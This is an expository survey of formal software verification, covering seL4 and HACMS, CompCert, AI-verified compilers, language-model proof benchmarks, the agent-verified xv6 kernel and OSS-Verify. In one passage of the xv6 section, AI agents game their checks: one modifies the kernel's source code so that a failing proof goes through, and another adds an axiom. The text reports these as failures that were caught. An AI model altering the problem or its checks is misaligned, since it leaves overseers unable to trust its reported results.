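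Each rebuilt aircraft had two main computers. The mission computer handled the camera and communication with the ground, and passed commands to the flight computer, which controlled the aircraft. On the helicopter's mission computer, seL4 isolated the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux, from the programs that handled encryption and commands. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that Boeing's engineers did most of this work, first moving the old software onto seL4 whole and then splitting it into separate parts.

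In the most demanding test, the programme gave the red team full administrator rights over the camera's copy of Linux, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. The attackers could stop the camera or send false data to the mission-management program, which checked the data it received, but they could not reach the encryption keys or the flight controls. The programme repeated the test on the February 2017 flight, with people on board, and added a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attack disabled some subsystems but did not affect flight safety.

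Much of the helicopter's software was unverified. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system that had not been formally verified. The team accepted this because all contact with the outside world passed through the mission computer. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified. The mission and encryption programs were written in Ivory, which prevents memory errors but does not ensure that a program behaves correctly. An attacker might have taken over the network software, which was written in ordinary C, but encryption would have stopped them from forging commands.

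DARPA's *HACMS* describes the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in the camera's partition. The integrity theorem supports this for a correctly configured system, but the argument connecting the theorems to the whole helicopter was partly informal. For example, the proof about the program that sets up the partitions covered a detailed model of the program, not its code. The red team's failure was useful evidence that these gaps were hard to exploit, at least for one team with limited time.

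The first rebuilt quadcopter also withstood six weeks of attack, but it did not yet use seL4. It ran a different operating system and memory-safe code, and it had a proof that it discarded any message without valid credentials. Its success is therefore weak evidence about seL4. In the helicopter's camera test, attackers targeted seL4's isolation directly.

### CompCert and the compiler

A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler preserves the program's meaning. If a faulty compiler computed 2 + len in 16 bits, the repaired packet function would again accept the malicious packet, even though the proof about its source would still be valid.

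The seL4 researchers dealt with this by checking the compiler's output for one program. Leroy instead proved a theorem about the compiler itself, which covers every program it compiles. CompCert translates C into assembly language, the readable form of machine code, through a series of intermediate languages. Its semantic-preservation theorem can be stated as follows:

If CompCert translates a source program S into assembly code A, and S has no undefined behaviour, then beh(A) ⊆ beh(S).

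A behaviour here consists of the program's inputs and outputs, in order, and whether it finishes or runs forever. The theorem is another case of refinement, with the source program as the specification. Any rule about inputs and outputs that holds for every behaviour of S also holds for every behaviour of A. Running time is not part of a behaviour, so the theorem does not rule out timing leaks introduced by the compiler.

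Undefined behaviour means an operation to which the C standard gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem does not apply to a run that reads out of bounds, so CompCert gives no protection against a flaw like Heartbleed. To rule out such flaws, someone has to prove the source program memory-safe. The theorem also covers only programs that CompCert translates successfully, so the compiler may still reject a valid program.

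Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr described the best independent test of CompCert in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs that avoided undefined behaviour and had only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, including the developers of the widely used GCC and LLVM.

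The researchers found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code. All were in its front end, the first stage of translation, which the proof did not cover at the time. One affected the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && x), which is always true in C. CompCert treated −1 as a very large unsigned number, so the comparison came out false. Leroy later extended the proof to cover conversions of this kind.

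Two further bugs came from the model of the target processor. The model omitted the size limit on a 16-bit field, so CompCert produced instructions containing numbers too large for it. The assembler, which processes the compiler's output, rejected them. In the verified middle part of CompCert, the researchers found none of the wrong-code bugs they had found in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and Csmith could no longer find any wrong-code errors in the development version.

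The bugs lay in unverified code and in an incomplete model, which fits the theorem closely and shows why those parts deserve more testing than the verified code. CompCert's proof stops at assembly language, so its users must also trust an assembler and a linker, the program that combines compiled files. CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of ML, extends its proof to machine code. Its developers have also used the compiler to compile itself inside a proof assistant, which gives them a proof about the compiler's own machine code.

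### Solidus, a compiler back end verified with AI

In July 2026 the investment firm Paradigm announced Solidus, a planned compiler for Solidity, the most popular language for smart contracts. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. AI agents wrote and verified the finished part of Solidus in Lean. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* cites a bug in a smart contract compiler that led to the theft of more than $50 million in July 2023.

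The existing Solidity compiler translates a smart contract into an intermediate language called Yul, then into instructions for the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), which runs it. Solidus has a verified back end for the second step only. Its theorem is that every compiled program gives the same outputs as its Yul source for all inputs, apart from details such as memory layout and gas. Gas is the fee users pay for computation, and a contract that runs out of it stops and undoes its changes. A compiled contract could therefore fail for lack of gas without contradicting the theorem.

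CompCert covers much more of the path from source to target than Solidus does. It starts from C, includes verified optimisations and produces code for real processors, and companies use it commercially. Solidus had no front end in July 2026, and Solidity had no official formal definition to verify one against. Paradigm's agents drafted a definition, and the company publicly challenged people to find places where the definition differs from the existing compiler. On Paradigm's tests, Solidus produced almost three times as much code as that compiler. Paradigm described the project as unaudited and not ready for use.

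The back end took about 1,700 hours of agent time over roughly ten weeks and cost about $150,000. The main agent was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6, and Harmonic's Aristotle system helped with the hardest proofs. Trustworthy Systems spent 25 person-years on seL4, and seven of those would probably have cost several times as much as the back end, but the two projects are too different to compare directly.

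People still made some of the important decisions. The agents spent days trying to prove that the source and compiled programs matched in every possible state of the outside world, including other contracts they might call. Paradigm's staff suggested proving instead that the programs match however the outside world works, as long as the same call gets the same answer. This claim was stronger but simpler, and it turned out to be easier to prove.

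The staff also decided which changes to the specification were acceptable, because agents that made these decisions themselves tended to drift from the goal or weaken it. Yet Paradigm says that no human read any of the code. If that includes the formal definitions of Yul and the EVM, the staff must have relied on the agents' explanations of them. The proof would not reveal an error in those definitions, just as CompCert's proof did not reveal the missing limit in its processor model.

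## Language models tested on seL4's own theorems

The seL4 repository contains tens of thousands of lemmas, each known to be provable because it has a human-written proof that Isabelle has accepted. Since 2024, several research groups have used these lemmas to measure how well language models write proofs about real software. The researchers delete a lemma's proof and give the model the statement, usually with some of the surrounding definitions and lemmas. The lemma counts as proved if Isabelle accepts the model's proof and the proof contains no placeholder such as `sorry`, which makes Isabelle accept a goal without proof.

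### Writing a whole proof at once

The simplest approach is to have the model write a complete proof. Selene, a benchmark from 2024, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4, which proved 27.06% of 340 seL4 theorems. FVEL, from the same year, gave two small open models extra training on seL4 proofs, but they proved less than 10% of a larger selection. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites both results and reports that its own model, AutoReal-Prover, proved 341 of 660 theorems, or 51.67%. AutoReal-Prover has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), few enough for a company to run it on its own computers.

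To train AutoReal-Prover, the group split existing seL4 proofs into about 200,000 steps and had another language model explain each one in English. AutoReal-Prover learned to write the steps and explanations together. Each explanation describes how a step changes the proof state, which consists of what remains to be proved and the available assumptions. This gives AutoReal-Prover practice tracking the state without consulting Isabelle.

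One theorem in the test, `lec_ex_cap_to`, states that when a kernel function looks up a list of capabilities, every capability it returns has a matching entry in the kernel's capability tables. The prompt included the function's definition and `mapME_set`, a lemma about applying an operation to each item in a list.

AutoReal-Prover first replaced the function's name with its definition, which showed that the function performs one lookup per item. It then used `wp` (short for "weakest precondition"), a tactic for proofs about programs. `wp` works backwards from a postcondition to what must be true beforehand, as Hoare's assignment rule does for `x := x + 1`, but with a library of lemmas about kernel operations. With `mapME_set`, `wp` reduced the claim about the whole list to a claim about a single lookup, and Isabelle's simplifier helped with the rest.

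For every theorem, the prompt included the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used, which made the task much easier. Someone proving a new theorem would have to find these in a huge library. On 105 of the theorems, the trained model proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. The original model, before this training, proved only 6 with the help.

Results also varied between parts of the seL4 proof. AutoReal-Prover proved 43% of the theorems in the confidentiality file but only 28% of those in the file on refinement to C, the part of the proof closest to the running code.

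### Searching one step at a time

A model that writes a whole proof without feedback cannot adjust when a step has an unexpected effect. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gets feedback from Isabelle after every step. The system is known as Stepwise, from an earlier title of the paper.

Their main example is a Hoare triple about swapping two capabilities. In words, it is:

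{no dangling pointers, and both capabilities are valid} cap_swap {no dangling pointers}

A dangling pointer is a reference to an object that no longer exists. The human proof unfolds the definition of `cap_swap`, then alternates `wp` and the simplifier until nothing is left to prove. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 failed to prove the theorem, even after several rounds of error messages. They misused `wp` and cited lemmas that do not exist. The researchers had switched off web search, so the models could not look up the names of seL4's lemmas.

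Stepwise uses a much smaller model inside a search:

1. The model reads the current proof state and proposes 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle runs each step and returns a new proof state or an error.
3. The system tries to repair the rejected steps. If a step cites a lemma that does not exist, the system substitutes real lemmas with similar names. If the tactic does not fit, it tries the cited lemmas with other common tactics.
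4. Two Isabelle tools, QuickCheck and Nitpick, look for counterexamples to the new states. The system discards any state that has one, because nobody can prove it, and also discards duplicates.
5. The system ranks the remaining states and continues from the best ones.

The ranking uses the probability that the model assigned to each step on the way to a state. For a state reached in n steps with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score is essentially the average of their logarithms:

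score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Without the division by n, every extra step would lower the score, and the search would neglect long proofs.

If the search fails, the system passes its 16 best states to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that selects relevant lemmas and calls automatic provers such as Z3. The search may have simplified the goal enough for Sledgehammer to finish, even if Sledgehammer could not prove the original theorem.

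Discarding duplicate and unprovable states saves a lot of work. For a lemma about overflow in signed arithmetic, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicate states, and 52% of the remaining states had counterexamples, so only about a quarter of the steps were worth following up.

Stepwise proved 2,167 seL4 theorems using a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 26,000 others. That is 77.6% of the theorems that were still valid, according to He and colleagues, but their failure analysis lists 692 unsolved theorems, which would make the rate 75.8%.

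Training on seL4 mattered more than model size. In a test on 200 theorems, He and colleagues replaced their small trained model with DeepSeek v3.2, a far larger model with no special training on seL4. DeepSeek proved 5.5% on its own and 52% with search, Sledgehammer and examples of similar proofs. The small model proved 70%.

*PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) uses language models without special training. Its system also searches step by step, but first finds proof states elsewhere in seL4 that resemble the current one and shows the model how those proofs continued. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, the system proved 85 of 100 theorems at the easiest of three levels and 40 of 100 at the next. With the stronger GPT-4.1, it proved only 69 and 33. The researchers suspect that their detailed prompt kept GPT-4.1 from using better strategies of its own.

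### Why the percentages do not form one scale

| System | Model | Theorems | Method and help | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene | GPT-4 | 340, sampled after filtering | Whole proofs, with the files each theorem depends on | 27.06% |
| AutoReal | 7 billion parameters, trained on seL4 | All 660 in ten important files | Up to 256 whole proofs, with the lemmas from the human proof | 51.67% |
| Stepwise | 7 billion parameters, trained on seL4 | About 2,800, from random samples and three separate parts of seL4 | Search, then Sledgehammer | 77.6% |
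| PROMISE | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 200, at two levels of difficulty | Search, with similar proofs as examples | 62.5% |

The rise from 27% to 78% in the table is not a reliable measure of progress, because each group chose different theorems, and a theorem with a one-line proof counts as much as one with a forty-line proof. Results for Selene's method show how much the choice of theorems matters. With GPT-4o, it proved 5.6% of the theorems He and colleagues chose. Ahn and colleagues rebuilt it with GPT-4.1, and it proved 54 of their 100 easiest theorems and 23 of the next 100.

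The number of attempts matters too. AutoReal-Prover's 51.67% allows 256 tries at each theorem, and with five tries it proved 37%.

Sledgehammer is a useful baseline because it contains no language model and comes with Isabelle. It proved 40.3% of Stepwise's theorems on its own, while FVEL's method proved only 7.8%. Stepwise beat Sledgehammer by 37 percentage points, and that margin is a better measure of Stepwise's contribution than the headline figure.

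Long proofs remain difficult. Stepwise proved only about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines. The 77.6% of all test theorems that it proved account for only 36.2% of the lines of human proof.

He and colleagues also estimate that Stepwise would save 79.8% of the human effort of writing proofs. This figure averages over theorems, so it gives short proofs too much weight as a measure of labour. Nearly all of the estimated saving comes from theorems that Stepwise proved unaided. When the researchers supplied the first half of every human proof, the success rate rose only from 77.6% to 79.2%, so an expert who got halfway through a hard proof would usually have to finish it alone.

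### Whether the models had seen the proofs

The seL4 proofs are public, so the training data for any of these models may include them. A model that reproduced memorized proofs would score well here and fail on new software.

Zhang and colleagues found that 94% of AutoReal-Prover's successful proofs differed from the human ones. Generated proofs resembled human ones less as they got longer, according to He and colleagues, who argue that memorised proofs would stay similar at any length. For one theorem about memory faults, the seL4 team wrote a one-line proof using specialised lemmas, while Stepwise found a 29-step proof that used none of them. Isabelle accepts both, but developers who later change the fault handler would probably prefer to maintain the shorter one.

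Different wording is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model could remember the crucial lemma and write the rest differently. The scores before special training are stronger evidence. AutoReal's original model proved 1 of 105 theorems, and Stepwise's original model proved none, even with the search. Models that had memorised the proofs should have done better. This argument does not rule out memorisation by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored well without special training.

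Near-copies within seL4 are another problem. PROMISE never retrieves the theorem it is proving, but for `akernel_invs` it retrieved `akernel_invs_det_ext`, which has almost the same statement and exactly the same proof. A human engineer would reuse that proof too, but the result gives no evidence that the model could have found it without the near-copy.

Stepwise's random samples carry a similar risk, since the training set may contain theorems closely related to the test theorems. He and colleagues therefore also tested 852 theorems from three parts of seL4 that were absent from training. Stepwise proved 69.8% of the valid ones, compared with 79.8% in one of the random samples. Sledgehammer proved about 41% in both sets. Some of Stepwise's ten-point drop is therefore probably due to unfamiliar material rather than harder theorems, but it retained most of its performance.

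### Coding agents on Rocq projects

The seL4 tests mostly used small or old models inside fixed procedures, whereas a coding agent decides when to search the repository, rewrite a proof or run the checker.

*RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent, also called RAIN, on existing Rocq projects, again with the human proofs removed. The agent searches the project for lemmas, edits a complete proof and runs Rocq. After an error, it receives the proof state at the point of failure. RAIN also temporarily skips the failed branch so that it can report errors in later branches, which Rocq would otherwise reveal one at a time.

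Using DeepSeek-v4-flash and one attempt per theorem, RAIN proved 68 of 71 theorems (95.8%) on one benchmark and 84 of 93 (90.3%) on another. Earlier specialised systems proved 53.5% of the theorems on the first benchmark and 65.6% on the second. Because an agent can edit files, a separate program checked that the agent had not changed the theorem, skipped part of the proof or added an axiom.

Ordinary coding agents did about as well as RAIN. With GPT-5.4 and ten runs per theorem, OpenAI's Codex proved 96 of 100 theorems at least once and RAIN proved 95. RAIN's main advantage is its price. With the DeepSeek model, it cost about 1.4 cents per attempt, half as much as Claude Code.

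Zhou and colleagues also have the best evidence against memorisation. They tested RAIN on 100 theorems from Parcas, a project that first appeared online five weeks after the release of the DeepSeek model. RAIN proved 98 of them at least once in ten runs, and 93% of all runs succeeded. Long proofs were again harder. On the main benchmark, the success rate per run fell from 96% to 52% for theorems whose human proofs had more than 30 steps, though there were only 11 of these.

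These results make it likely that the seL4 percentages understate what agents could do by late 2026. But the results come from different projects and a different proof assistant, so they do not mean that an agent would prove 90% of seL4's theorems.

Agents do less well on claims that nobody is known to have proved by hand. In *ProofCoder*, Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026) tested their agent, running GPT-6 Sol, on statements that verification tools had generated from annotated C programs. It proved 120 of 200 statements from a software verification competition and 48 of 80 about Linux kernel code, including functions that copy memory and strings. Both rates are 60%, compared with about 47% for AutoRocq, an earlier agent using the same model. The researchers chose the 200 largest competition statements they had. Some of the statements may be false, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

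A typical statement came from a loop over an array. The invariant covered every index below i, but the agent had to prove a bound for an index j that could also equal i. ProofCoder first applied the invariant directly, which required a proof of j < i in Rocq, but the available facts gave only j ≤ i. The agent went back and split the proof into two cases, using the invariant for j < i and another available fact for j = i. Keeping the good part of a failed proof was valuable, because a version that started again after every error proved only 81 of the 200 competition statements.

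### What people had already written

In ordinary verification, a proof may fail because the claim is false. The seL4 tests almost entirely avoid this problem. However, of 241 failures that He and colleagues examined, 23 involved a counterexample, probably because the researchers had accidentally dropped an assumption when extracting the theorem from seL4.

People had also done most of the planning. They had written the specification, found the invariants and divided the argument into lemmas that were true, useful and small enough to prove. The human proof of the theorem about swapping capabilities relies on a lemma about storing a single capability, which someone had to prove first. Someone also had to decide that every kernel operation should keep the kernel free of dangling pointers. Invariants like this one took most of the seL4 team's effort, and a test on isolated lemmas does not measure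 the ability to choose new ones.

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes the same gap from a user's point of view. Claude Code completed many complex proof steps by itself, but it still needed a person to manage the project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, use agents for the larger job of verifying a whole kernel.

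## An operating system kernel verified by AI agents

In September 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, two computer scientists at MIT, published a proof about an entire operating system kernel. AI agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the proofs and many of the intermediate specifications, and Rocq checked their work. An October version added proofs about programs that run on the kernel.

The kernel, xv6, is a small teaching version of Unix that Kaashoek wrote with colleagues. It runs many processes (running programs) on several processor cores and gives them files, pipes and a console. Its file system recovers after a power failure. In September the kernel had 6,593 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,607 instructions for RISC-V, an open processor standard. Its developers did not design it for verification, and the researchers changed little apart from fixing bugs.

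### Why concurrency is hard

Suppose two cores each add 1 to a shared counter that contains 5. Each core loads the value, adds 1 and stores the result. If both load 5 before either stores, both store 6 and one increment disappears. The six steps can interleave in 20 ways, and only two of them give 7. With 100 steps on each core, there are about 9 × 10^58 ways.

In xv6, a timer or device can also interrupt a core in the middle of kernel code, and the interrupted code may resume on a different core. The disk reads and writes memory on its own, and the power may fail at any moment. Nobody can check every possible order of events, so the proof needs a way to reason about one piece of code at a time.

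### Separation logic

In ordinary Hoare logic, a fact about the value at one pointer may stop being true when the program writes through another pointer to the same address. Separation logic avoids this with assertions about ownership. The assertion a ↦ v means that address a contains the value v, and that only the holder of the assertion may use that address. The symbol * joins assertions about separate parts of memory, so a ↦ 3 * b ↦ 7 implies that a and b are different addresses. If the program then writes 4 to b, the result is a ↦ 3 * b ↦ 4, with no separate argument needed to show that a still contains 3.

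The general principle is the frame rule:

if {P} c {Q}, then {P * R} c {Q * R}

Here R describes any memory that c does not need. A proof about a function needs to cover only the few addresses the function uses, and it still holds when the function is part of a much larger program.

Concurrent separation logic extends this to threads, sequences of instructions that run at the same time. Two threads cannot own the same address at once, so a proof about one thread can treat the memory it owns as if nothing else were running. Shared memory belongs to an invariant, an assertion that must be true at every instant. A thread may use this memory only during a single indivisible step, and the invariant must be true again when the step ends.

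A lock for the counter shows how ownership moves. The lock contains 0 when it is free and 1 when a core has taken it. Its invariant is:

(lock ↦ 0 * count ↦ n, for some n) or lock ↦ 1

To take the lock, a core executes an instruction that writes 1 and returns the old value in one indivisible step. If the old value was 1, another core has the lock, so the first core tries again. If it was 0, the invariant owned the counter, but it doesn't have to own it now that the lock contains 1. The proof for this core takes ownership of the counter, and the core can load, add and store without interference. To release the lock, the core writes 0, and its proof must return ownership of the counter to the invariant. This argument covers every possible order of the cores' steps without listing them, because no code can access the counter without owning it.

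### Extending the logic to the hardware

*Islaris* (Sammler, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) had already applied separation logic to Arm and RISC-V machine code using authoritative models of the processors, but only to small programs without concurrency. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's framework, MachCSL, covers a whole computer. It combines the official RISC-V model with the researchers' own models of shared memory, devices and power failures.

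In MachCSL, ownership can cover processor registers as well as memory. MachCSL treats the disk as another thread. When the kernel asks the disk to fill a buffer, ownership of the buffer passes to the disk and returns to the kernel when the disk finishes. A power failure ends every thread and destroys everything the threads own, so a separate invariant that survives the failure owns the contents of the disk.

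The model also divides each instruction into smaller steps. To fetch an instruction, a core usually has to translate the instruction's address by reading the page table, which records the memory that each process may use. Another core may change the table between two of these reads, and the proof has to cover that case.

At this level, the processor executes instructions until the power goes off, and an interrupt may redirect it at almost any point. There is no such thing as a function that finishes and returns, so MachCSL's specifications for instructions and kernel functions have no postconditions. The specification for taking a lock is roughly that the processor can safely run forever from the function's first instruction, provided that it can safely run forever from the return address with the lock held, which the caller's proof must establish. Together, the specifications lead to the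 single claim that the processor can run safely from the moment it powers on.

The kernel must also withstand programs that nobody has seen, so the proof covers every instruction a process could execute. It shows that each instruction either leaves the kernel's memory intact or passes control to the kernel at the proper entry point.

The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. At one point xv6 divides the distance between two addresses by 360. The compiler, GCC, replaced the division with a shift, which divides by 8, and a multiplication by the inverse of 45 modulo 2^64. This works only because the distance is always a multiple of 360, which the proof also had to establish.

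### What the theorems cover

A specification in separation logic can be provable but useless. If its precondition requires owning the same address twice, no caller can satisfy it, so the specification is true of any code. The researchers guard against this with an adequacy theorem, which turns the separation-logic proof into a statement about every run of the modelled machine. To prove the theorem, they had to show that every invariant can be set up.

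The theorem is that the kernel's invariants hold at every step, no matter which programs users run or how often the power fails. It follows that no process can corrupt the kernel, the kernel's internal consistency checks never fail, and the file system stays consistent.

The general adequacy theorem depends on 795 definitions spanning 6,660 lines, plus external models and libraries. The RISC-V model alone adds more than 21,000 lines. A narrower theorem about file system consistency needs only 499 definitions and 4,035 lines. Its statement contains no separation logic, so readers can check the statement without learning that logic.

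The October version also has a theorem about console output. It covers a small set of commands that print text, save it to files, display files or search them. If a user types only these commands, the console shows only output that they may produce, including certain error messages. This requires the shell, the other programs and the kernel functions they use to work together correctly. If a user overwrites the shell with junk, the guarantee about output no longer holds, but the kernel stays protected.

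None of the theorems guarantees progress, so a kernel that stopped responding forever would satisfy them, although the lock specifications do enforce an ordering that prevents the most common deadlocks. The kernel also still halts deliberately if it runs out of space in memory for certain file records, so a hostile program could presumably stop the machine by opening enough files. The theorems do not rule out one process learning another's secrets. They also assume a stricter ordering of memory operations than the RISC-V standard requires, so they do not cover every RISC-V processor.

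### How people and agents divided the work

The project took 102 days and 7,715 commits (saved sets of changes). It produced 1,597,440 lines of Rocq. Tools generated 331,166 of these, mainly by translating the processor model and the compiled programs, and agents wrote the rest.

The surviving records, which lack about 9% of the sessions, contain 6,058 prompts from the two researchers. Half were no longer than 13 words, and most asked an agent to finish a proof or to specify and prove a function. In the long prompts, the researchers chose an abstraction or rejected one that an agent had proposed.

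Choosing abstractions was the agents' main weakness. Their first specifications for the file system described the individual bytes on the disk, and the proofs became too complicated to finish. The researchers made them define files, directories and a file system tree, and state the specifications in those terms. The agents also needed help deciding which thread should own what. Once a function had a clear specification and suitable invariants, they were good at proving it correct. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) supports this last point, because its agent proved every theorem in some very demanding separation-logic libraries when given the statements.

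When a goal was vague, agents could spend days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. The researchers then discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal, which in three cases took three attempts. Reviews by other agents helped with one especially difficult redesign, on which an agent had been stuck for about two days. The researchers gave its plans to two reviewing agents, and after about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the original agent completed the proof in two hours.

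Some agents changed the problem instead of solving it. One could not prove that the function for creating a file record was safe, because a bug elsewhere in the kernel made the proof impossible, so it altered the kernel's source code. The researchers noticed because the agent could not upload the change to the official repository. In another attempt, the agent added an axiom, which showed up in an automatic report of the main theorem's axioms.

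Rocq did not catch a more worrying error. The existing crash-safety theorem assumed that the machine restarted with a fresh disk after every crash, so it did not cover recovery of the old one. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it. They found the error only because, near the end of the kernel proof, they made a routine request for an agent to file away the notes on completed work, and it replied that crash safety was unfinished.

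The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also rented several computers. The flat subscription price probably understates the cost of the computation, because the agents read 174.3 billion tokens (short pieces of text), nearly all of them reread from a cache. Even at ten cents per million tokens, that would have cost about $17,000.

### The bugs

The work uncovered 13 bugs: ten in the kernel, one in its text-search program, one in the official RISC-V model and one in a tool that translates that model into Lean. The bug behind the failed proof about file records was a race between two processes. While deleting a file, one process marked the file's record as free before finishing with it. Another process could reuse the record in that gap, and in some cases the record was then lost until the next reboot.

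Other bugs mattered more for security. A program could create so many links to one file that the link counter overflowed, and deleting a link then crashed the kernel. A core could also execute leftover instructions from an earlier program because the kernel did not clear the instruction cache before running the next program.

The researchers found one bug only when they combined two valid proofs. Kernel messages and program output both went to the console, but each route checked for space in the console's queue under its own lock, so together they could overflow it. Each proof required ownership of the queue, and the adequacy theorem could not satisfy both.

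### A comparison with seL4

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Isolating components in critical systems | Teaching |
| Size | 8,700 lines of C | 6,593 lines of C and assembly |
| File system and disk driver | Outside the kernel | Inside the kernel and verified |
| Processor cores | One | Several |
| Level of the proof | C, extended to machine code on some processors | Machine code |
| Main result | Every behaviour of the kernel matches an abstract specification | The kernel's invariants always hold, and some commands print only permitted output |
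| Secrecy between components | Proved for some configurations, excluding timing | Not proved |
| Human effort | About 20 person-years for the 2009 proof | Less than one person-year |

The upper estimate for xv6 assumes that two people worked every day for 102 days. That is 204 person-days, a little less than an ordinary working year. The 20 person-years for seL4 include work on general tools, and the 102 days include building MachCSL, so the two totals can be roughly compared. The seL4 total is about 20 times larger.

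AI does not account for all of that difference. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used a mature library for concurrent separation logic and an official processor model, neither of which existed in 2009. Kaashoek already knew the kernel well, and both researchers had spent years verifying file systems by hand. The seL4 team also proved more about what its kernel does.

In other respects, xv6 was harder to verify than seL4. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes how Klein, Andronick and colleagues designed seL4 to make verification manageable. Its verified version checks for interrupts at only a few points in the kernel, and its proof leaves out devices that write directly to memory. The xv6 proof had to deal with both. Without agents, a proof about every instruction would probably have been too tedious to attempt.

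The agents' proofs are long, with about 110 lines of kernel-specific Rocq for each line of xv6, compared with about 23 lines of Isabelle for each line of seL4. Some of this length is avoidable, because an agent later translated the whole development into Lean at about half the size. The Lean version also took about a fifth of the time to check.

### From a teaching kernel to a production kernel

The xv6 proof shows that two experts with AI agents can verify an existing concurrent kernel in months, including parts that earlier kernel proofs left out. But xv6 has no networking or user accounts, and it supports only a few devices. At xv6's ratio of proof to code, each million lines of Linux kernel code would need about 110 million lines of proof, and more complicated interactions could raise that ratio.

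A production kernel would benefit greatly from such a proof. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) reports that AI agents found and wrote patches for 948 Linux flaws that could give a program more privileges than it should have. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. The theorem that no process can corrupt xv6 rules out many flaws of this kind, although a kernel with user accounts would also need a specification of what each user may do.

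Production kernels change constantly, and even a small edit to xv6 can move addresses throughout the compiled program and break many proofs. The researchers updated their proofs for 26 new versions of the source code. A typical update took an agent 35 minutes and needed two human prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours because a new check in the code changed a specification as well as the addresses. These results are encouraging for maintenance, but xv6 changed far less than Linux does.

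Engineers could instead verify a production kernel one component at a time. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes applying AI provers to Binder, a Linux driver that Android uses to pass messages between processes. The company translates most of the driver's Rust code into Lean without modifying it first. Where its tools do not support a feature, engineers write a substitute model and automatically check it against the original. A flaw elsewhere in the Linux kernel could still corrupt a verified driver's memory.

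## Proofs that 123 open-source libraries do not crash

The agents that verified xv6 needed two experts to help them choose what to prove. Doing the same for thousands of other programs would take a lot of expert time. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published the results of OSS-Verify, a project that avoids most of this work. They turned tests that developers had already written into theorems, and Claude proved the theorems about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic reports that the work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

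### From a test to a theorem

The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, the company had already found thousands of vulnerabilities and stability bugs by fuzzing parts of its Chrome browser and wanted to offer the same service to others. Google's partner was the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund that technology companies set up after Heartbleed.

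A library does nothing until another program calls it, so fuzzing one requires a test harness, a short program that feeds inputs to the library and checks for failure. A harness for the packet function from the first section might look like this:

```
test(p, n):
    if n < 2: return
    out := new array of 65,535 bytes
    copy_message(p, n, out)
```

The fuzzer repeatedly calls `test`, the harness's entry point, with different packets. Some libraries have several entry points, and OSS-Verify covered 239 in total.

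A program that reads one byte too many often keeps running without any visible error. OSS-Fuzz therefore compiles C and C++ code with sanitizers, which add checks that turn many silent errors into crashes. AddressSanitizer checks for invalid memory accesses, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checks for undefined behaviour.

OSS-Verify keeps the harness and the sanitizers but replaces the inputs that a fuzzer happens to try with all inputs up to a limit:

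for every input x under 64 MB and every environment e in the model, running `test` on x in e ends normally

The environment e covers how the operating system responds and where the program's data sits in memory. A program ends normally if it finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition in the code that stops the program if it is false. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

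Unlike the xv6 theorems, this one rules out infinite loops. It does not limit running time, so a library that took years to process a malicious file would still satisfy it.

Assertions also let a harness test more than the absence of crashes. Many compression harnesses compress the input, decompress the result and check that it matches the original. Proving that the check never fails establishes that

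decompress(compress(x)) = x

for every x under 64 MB, so the library never loses data within that limit. But a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would also pass. And this harness runs the decompressor only on files that the library itself has compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file designed to break it. Covering that attack requires another harness, which passes arbitrary bytes straight to the decompressor.

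The theorem may not rule out memory errors that the sanitizers miss. AddressSanitizer puts forbidden zones around blocks of memory, so it can miss a read that jumps over a zone and lands in another valid block. A proof about all inputs reduces this problem, because an attacker who can choose how far the read jumps can usually also make it land in a forbidden zone, which would make the theorem false. An overflow from one field of a record into the next can still go undetected, because there is normally no forbidden zone between fields.

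### Proving, patching and trying again

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pipeline works but criticises its specifications. The pipeline first compiles the library and its harness into one statically linked program for RISC-V processors. Static linking copies all the library code that the program needs into a single file, so the program's behaviour depends only on its machine code and on the processor and operating system that run it.

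Theorem supplied formal models of RISC-V and of Linux processes. A tool combines these models with the program to generate the theorem, so neither a person nor a language model writes the specification. Claude then tries to prove the theorem in Rocq.

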